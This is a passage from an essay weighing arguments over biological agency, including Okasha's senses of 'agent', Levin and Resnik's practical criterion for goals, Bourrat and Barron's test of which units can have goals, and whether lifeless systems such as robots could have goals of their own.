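DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that there is no evidence that thinking of organisms as agents advances research, and that feedback that evolved at many scales explains the same phenomena better. They mainly criticise the idea of organismal agency, but their argument also applies to the tadpoles and flatworms, where feedback between neighbouring tissues is the obvious alternative explanation to a stored goal. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco regards agency as a psychological concept and thinks that extending it to all of biology risks implying that every living thing has a hidden self-awareness.

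In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that anyone claiming that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency needs strong proof, but he objects that DiFrisco and Gawne criticise a broad set of views. In his earlier survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), he says that biologists can treat agency as real without threatening the Modern Synthesis, the combination of genetics and natural selection that is central to evolutionary theory. That compatibility makes the claim that agency is real easier to defend, but also less significant. *Quanta* reports the complaint that organismal agency is then only a new description of something scientists have always known.

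Part of the disagreement arises because "agent" has several meanings. In 2024 Okasha distinguished four. A minimal agent does things and is not merely acted on. An intelligent agent responds flexibly to its surroundings in ways that serve its goals. A rational agent chooses as if it were maximising something, and an intentional agent has beliefs and desires. *E. coli* is an agent in the minimal sense and perhaps the intelligent one, but its chemotaxis is not evidence that it has beliefs. DiFrisco's worry about self-awareness concerns agents with minds, so it is not an objection to calling a bacterium an agent only in the sense that it swims by its own power. However, calling it an agent in that sense does not support conclusions that depend on a stronger one.

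A different worry is that anything that settles into a state will count as having a goal. Levin invites this worry by writing that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics. Levin and Resnik deny that all matter has some intelligence. They require at least persistence and plasticity, which they think a thermostat has and a lump of granite lacks. This requirement does not exclude enough, because a ball in a bowl also has both.

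Their better answer is a practical one, that a system has a goal when the methods people use on goal-directed systems predict and control it well. Physics already predicts the ball well, so calling the bottom of the bowl its goal adds nothing. By contrast, people can control a room's temperature by turning a thermostat's dial, without knowing anything about the circuit inside.

As evidence that this approach works on tissues, Levin and Resnik cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led to a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate. They take large results from small interventions as a sign that cells can manage the details themselves. But a small intervention can also trigger a fixed sequence of steps, as when pressing a button starts a washing machine's programme. The tadpoles are better evidence than the leg because their faces largely recovered from a disturbance.

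Levin and Resnik also argue that knowing the molecular mechanisms was not enough to discover these effects, and that researchers found them by looking for goals. Even if they are right, an idea can lead to a discovery without being true. Johannes Kepler found one of his laws of planetary motion while looking for musical harmonies in the planets' orbits. A fairer test would ask some biologists to model a flatworm as pursuing a target shape and others to model its electrical and chemical feedback, then compare their predictions about a disturbance that neither group has seen.

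Defining goals by their usefulness also makes them depend on what observers know. A biologist in 1960 could predict where bacteria would swim only by supposing that they were looking for food. Today's biologists can use the mechanism instead, but the bacteria have not lost a goal. Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency depends on the observer, but they also say that a goal *exists* where the methods work. That claim is much harder to accept if a goal is supposed to be a fact about the bacterium.

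### Which unit has the goal?

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate the question of whether it is useful to attribute a goal to something from whether it could have a goal at all. To answer the second question, they imagine moving the thing to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms pass this test, as do many cells and whole honeybee colonies. Genes fail because they need other machinery to copy them. Organs and most tissues fail because they die unless someone connects them to a blood supply. By this test, the tadpole may have the goal of a normal face, but its jaw does not. Bourrat and Barron use the term "metonymic fallacy" for attributing to a part a goal that belongs only to the whole.

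Bourrat and Barron think it can be useful to describe things as if they had goals, such as a gene "trying" to spread. This shorthand can suggest hypotheses, but it can also mislead. Biologists once said that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how far the workers collectively control her. Levin and Daniel Dennett had accused biologists of teleophobia, an irrational fear of talking about goals. Bourrat and Barron reply that "teleophilia", seeing goals everywhere, is at least as harmful.

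Levin thinks that agents contain smaller agents and form parts of larger ones, so he does not look for a single right level of agency. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of a whole that does not achieve the goals of its parts, if the parts have goals. They mixed bubble cells that sorted into decreasing order with selection cells that sorted into increasing order. Every cell followed its own rule, but the list stopped with only 42.5 per cent of the cells in increasing order, so the list as a whole was sorted in neither direction.

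Levin and Resnik also count computer programs, robots and corporations as possible agents. Levin holds that agency doesn't depend on a particular material and that natural selection is only one way to produce it. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, an earlier statement of the framework, was meant to allow comparisons between living and artificial agents. On this view, a system need not be alive to have a goal, and a goal we attribute to one system may instead belong to one of its parts or to a larger system that includes it.

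The experiments give some support to the point about parts and wholes, since the mixed list did something that none of its cells' rules were designed to produce. They do not settle the point about life. The bacteria, tadpoles and flatworms are all alive, so they cannot show what is possible without life. The sorting lists and the models of gene networks are not alive, but they have goals only under a definition that already allows lifeless things to have them. Someone who requires closure of constraints could accept every result and still deny that a list of numbers has a goal.

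Levin's case for lifeless agents therefore rests on other arguments. He argues that engineers could build a robot with any proportion of living brain cells, and that there is no number of cells at which it would suddenly acquire a mind. This again counts against a sharp line, but it does not show that a robot with no living cells has a mind. He also argues that if a process as short-sighted as evolution can produce minds, engineers should be able to as well. This is a reason to think that a machine could have goals of its own, but it does not show whether any existing machine does.
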